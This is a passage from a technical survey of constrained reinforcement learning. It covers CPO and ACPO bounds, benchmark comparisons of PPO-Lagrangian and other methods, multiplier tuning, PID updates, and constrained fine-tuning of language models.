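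The agent can estimate the first term from data it already has, but this term does not account for π visiting different states. The second term bounds the resulting error. It contains 1/(1 − γ)² because one changed action can affect every later state.

CPO's idealised update picks the policy with the highest average reward advantage, subject to two conditions: V_c(π_k) plus the first term is at most b, and the average KL divergence from π_k is at most δ. The new policy then satisfies

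V_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + √(2δ)·γε_c/(1 − γ)².

The bound holds for any class of policies, including neural networks, but it is loose. A cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted limit of about 2.5 for γ = 0.99. With δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 0.01, the bound allows the discounted cost to exceed that limit by 14.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" also derives a stricter update that keeps every policy within the limit if the initial policy is within it. This update adds a penalty on the KL divergence to the constraint, but the paper rejects it because its steps would be too small. With the same numbers, a current policy 1 below the limit and a first term of zero, the KL divergence could be at most about 0.00005, which is 1/200 of δ.

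The usual implementation approximates even the looser update. It linearises the reward and cost terms in the network's weights, replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic function and estimates everything from a batch of trajectories. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no nearby policy meets the constraint, the bound does not apply, and the implementation takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. ε_c is a maximum over all states, so sampled data cannot confirm its value.

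As γ approaches 1, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² grows without limit, so CPO's bound is useless for average-reward problems. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes Average-Constrained Policy Optimization (ACPO) as the first practical deep method for these problems. ACPO's bound depends on how the states mix under the policies instead of on γ.

Mixing matters because small policy changes can have large effects in slowly mixing problems. In the earlier problem, staying in state 1 earns utility and staying in state 2 earns reward. An agent that switches states with probability 1% per step has an average utility of about 0.50. If it instead leaves state 1 with probability 2%, its average utility drops to about 0.33. ACPO combines the new bound with trust-region updates, and Agnihotri reports that it outperformed Lagrangian versions of two other methods, over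 five runs each.

### Benchmark results

Spoor and colleagues recall that simple Lagrangian methods were competitive in early results on Safety Gym. But Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the Lagrange multiplier oscillates and overshoots, which leads to constraint violations during training.

The largest recent test is *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which moved the simulation to graphics processors and could therefore train each agent for 500 million steps. It compared plain PPO and seven constrained methods on eight tasks with three difficulty levels, using ten random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode.

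The final PPO-Lagrangian policy's average cost over the seeds met the limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, and was 25.3 in the remaining one. Plain PPO also met the limit in three of the 24, so those three are weak evidence that the multiplier helped. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 20 of the other 21.

| Task and level | Cost, plain PPO | Cost, PPO-Lagrangian | Reward, PPO-Lagrangian | Highest reward within the limit |
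|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 (reach goals, avoid hazards) | 100.4 | 24.9 | 34.3 | 34.3 (PPO-Lagrangian) |
| Point Goal 3 | 192.7 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 56.0 (P3O) |
| Point Push 1 (push a block to a goal) | 227.7 | 17.6 | 26.6 | 64.3 (FOCOPS) |
| Point Circle 1 (circle inside a boundary) | 45.0 | 25.3 | 89.9 | 114.5 (CRPO) |
| Reacher Reach 3 (move an arm past hazards) | 105.6 | 23.1 | 18.5 | 125.4 (FOCOPS) |
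| Humanoid Velocity 1 (run below a speed limit) | 1,153.0 | 12.0 | 2,442.8 | 2,442.8 (PPO-Lagrangian) |

P3O raises a penalty weight while the cost is too high, and FOCOPS limits each update with a trust region. Comparing their rewards with PPO-Lagrangian's gives a lower bound on how much reward PPO-Lagrangian loses. On the hardest version of Point Goal, P3O earned eight times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian and still met the cost limit.

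More randomness in the policy reduced this loss. In shorter runs on Point Push, with three seeds and 300 million steps, raising the weight of an entropy bonus from 0 to 0.005 and then to 0.02 increased PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 4.7 to 25.3 and then to 70.1. This is consistent with poor exploration being the problem, but exploration is not the only explanation, because narrowing the clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 also increased the reward, from 25.3 to 81.2. The cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1 in all these runs.

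The final costs don't show violations during training. On the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit earlier in the run but ended well within it. Tomilin and colleagues measured the hard violation per episode, which is the average of [cost − 25]₊ over training. For P3O on the same task, it was more than 25, or more than 6 million units of excess cost over the 250,000 episodes of a run.

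Results also vary a lot between seeds. Averaged over tasks and methods, the 95% confidence interval for the final score was ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

Spoor and colleagues found similar variation on four speed-limit tasks. Near the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian's mean costs ranged from 22.3 to 27.8 against a limit of 25, with standard deviations of 5 to 15. They warn that individual runs may violate the constraint even when the average is safe.

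Single episodes can be much worse. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* tested PPO-Lagrangian on a car-driving task after 1 and 2 million training steps, with three seeds and 200 test episodes per run. The cost exceeded the limit in 20.8% of the episodes, and in most of those it was more than four times the limit (13.2% of all episodes).

### Sensitivity to the multiplier's learning rate

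Older sources describe Lagrangian methods as sensitive to the learning rate η. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that oscillations in the multiplier noticeably distorted the learning curves. According to *Safety-Gymnasium*, a high rate causes excessive oscillation and a low one slows convergence. OmniSafe warns that a high rate may reduce reward while a low one may leave the constraint violated.

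Tomilin and colleagues found that the final cost was much less sensitive to the learning rate. They tried rates of 3, 10 and 30 for 500 million steps, with three seeds each. Their update uses cost per step, so these rates are not comparable with 0.035. The final cost stayed between 24.5 and 25.2 on Point Goal and Point Push. On Reacher Reach it was 24.0, 22.3 and 28.3, so only the highest rate led to a clear violation.

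These findings are compatible. A long run gives the multiplier time to settle, and the final cost doesn't show what happened earlier in training. The rates also differed by only a factor of ten. The effect on reward is harder to judge. On Reacher Reach, the reward fell from 56.8 to 40.6 as the rate increased, but the main experiment, which used ten seeds, gave 100.2 with nominally the same settings that produced the 56.8.

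### Constrained fine-tuning of language models

The same Lagrangian applies to fine-tuning a language model. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so an episode has one step. One may want to maximise a helpfulness score r while keeping the average harmlessness score g at or above b. Fine-tuning usually also penalises the KL divergence from the original model π_ref, with a weight τ. For a fixed multiplier, the best policy is then

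π(a | x) ∝ π_ref(a | x) · exp{ [r(x, a) + Y g(x, a)]/τ }.

If the model could assign any probability to any response, strong duality would hold under the Slater condition, because the objective is concave in these probabilities and the constraint is linear. The KL penalty also removes the jump between actions. Suppose two responses have the same values as actions A and B, and the original model is equally likely to give either. With τ = 0.1 and b = 0.7, the multiplier Y ≈ 1.085 makes the model choose B exactly 70% of the time.

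These results describe the exact optimum and do not guarantee that gradient steps on a network with billions of weights will find it. MOPO, the language-model method in Agnihotri's thesis, maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. Its analysis gives a condition on the thresholds under which the optimum is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy improves one objective without worsening another. The claims that MOPO scales to models with billions of parameters and is robust to its settings rest on experiments. The thesis also proves regret bounds for learning from preferences, but these apply to separate algorithms, one of which is for linear bandits.

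A guarantee on g would still be limited, because g is usually a learned model of human judgement. The constraint is also an average over prompts, so if harmlessness scores range from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.95 allows completely harmful responses to 5% of prompts.

### Has theory improved the methods?

The best evidence that theory helps comes from multiplier updates. Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat that adjusts heating. Their PID update sets

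Y = max{0, K_P·(C̄ − b) + K_I·(running total of C̄ − b) + K_D·(recent rise in C̄)}.

The standard update corresponds to the K_I term alone. In the problem with actions A and B, the utility shortfall takes the place of C̄ − b. With K_I = 0.01 and a policy step size of 0.1, the standard update makes the probability of A oscillate near the solution with a period of about 400 updates, and the oscillation does not die out. Adding the K_P term with K_P = 1 makes the oscillation shrink to about a third of its size every 80 updates.

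Experiments partly confirm this benefit. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, the PID version violated the constraint less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method violated it. However, its final policies met the limit in only 79% of cases, compared with 96% for PPO-Lagrangian. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the PID update needs careful tuning and isn't consistently better. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of unknown disturbances to the controller. These improvements are based on control theory, and none of them depends on a regret bound.

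Pessimism and fallback policies are more closely connected to the theorems. SOOPER's safety proof keeps its structure when neural networks replace the kernel model, and SOOPER met its average cost limits in the experiments. The proof requires accurate uncertainty estimates, and Wendl and colleagues suggest recalibrating a model's estimates after training, which is an empirical correction.

CMDP theory also explains some results. It predicts that a fixed multiplier may not determine the right policy, as in the problem with actions A and B. For each task, Spoor and colleagues chose the fixed multiplier at which the cost curve crossed 25. On the four speed-limit tasks, these multipliers gave costs of only 0.5 to 6.3, whereas automatic updates came close to 25. This fits the prediction, but noise may also have contributed, and Spoor and colleagues attribute some of their deviations to smoothing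 of the curves. The theory also implies that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the cost limit. Consistent with this, when Tomilin and colleagues changed PPO-Lagrangian's limit to 15 or 35, the stricter limit reduced the reward by much more than the looser one increased it.

A stronger theorem does not necessarily mean better results. CRPO's guarantee covers policies that individually passed a cost test, yet its final policies exceeded the limit in ten of the 24 combinations. In seven of those, the cost was at most 26.3. CRPO switches between raising reward and reducing cost when the cost crosses the limit, so its final policy can easily end up slightly above the limit.

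### Failed assumptions and failed methods

As critics of the theory say, no regret bound covers the networks in these benchmarks, but a method can still work without one. PPO-Lagrangian violates the assumptions in almost every respect, yet it brought the final cost to about the limit or below in all 24 combinations. Conversely, NPG-PD satisfies every assumption of its theorem in the problem with actions A and B, but its final policy plays one action almost exclusively.

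One can also test a trained policy directly, without assuming anything about how it learned, as *CORE-RL* does when it issues reliability certificates for black-box policies. But a test that assumes nothing about the distribution of costs needs a lot of data. If an episode's cost can be anywhere between 0 and 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 99% margin of error of ±144 after the 128 test episodes Tomilin and colleagues used. Reducing it to ±1 would take about 2.6 million episodes.

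When a constrained agent fails, comparing it with an unconstrained one helps to find the cause. Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents from camera images. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy, including unconstrained PPO, so the constraint cannot be the main reason. On the other three, the constrained agents earned less reward and kept to the cost limit less reliably than they did with direct measurements of the state. The violations could come from inaccurate cost critics or from a policy that cannot recognise hazards, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.
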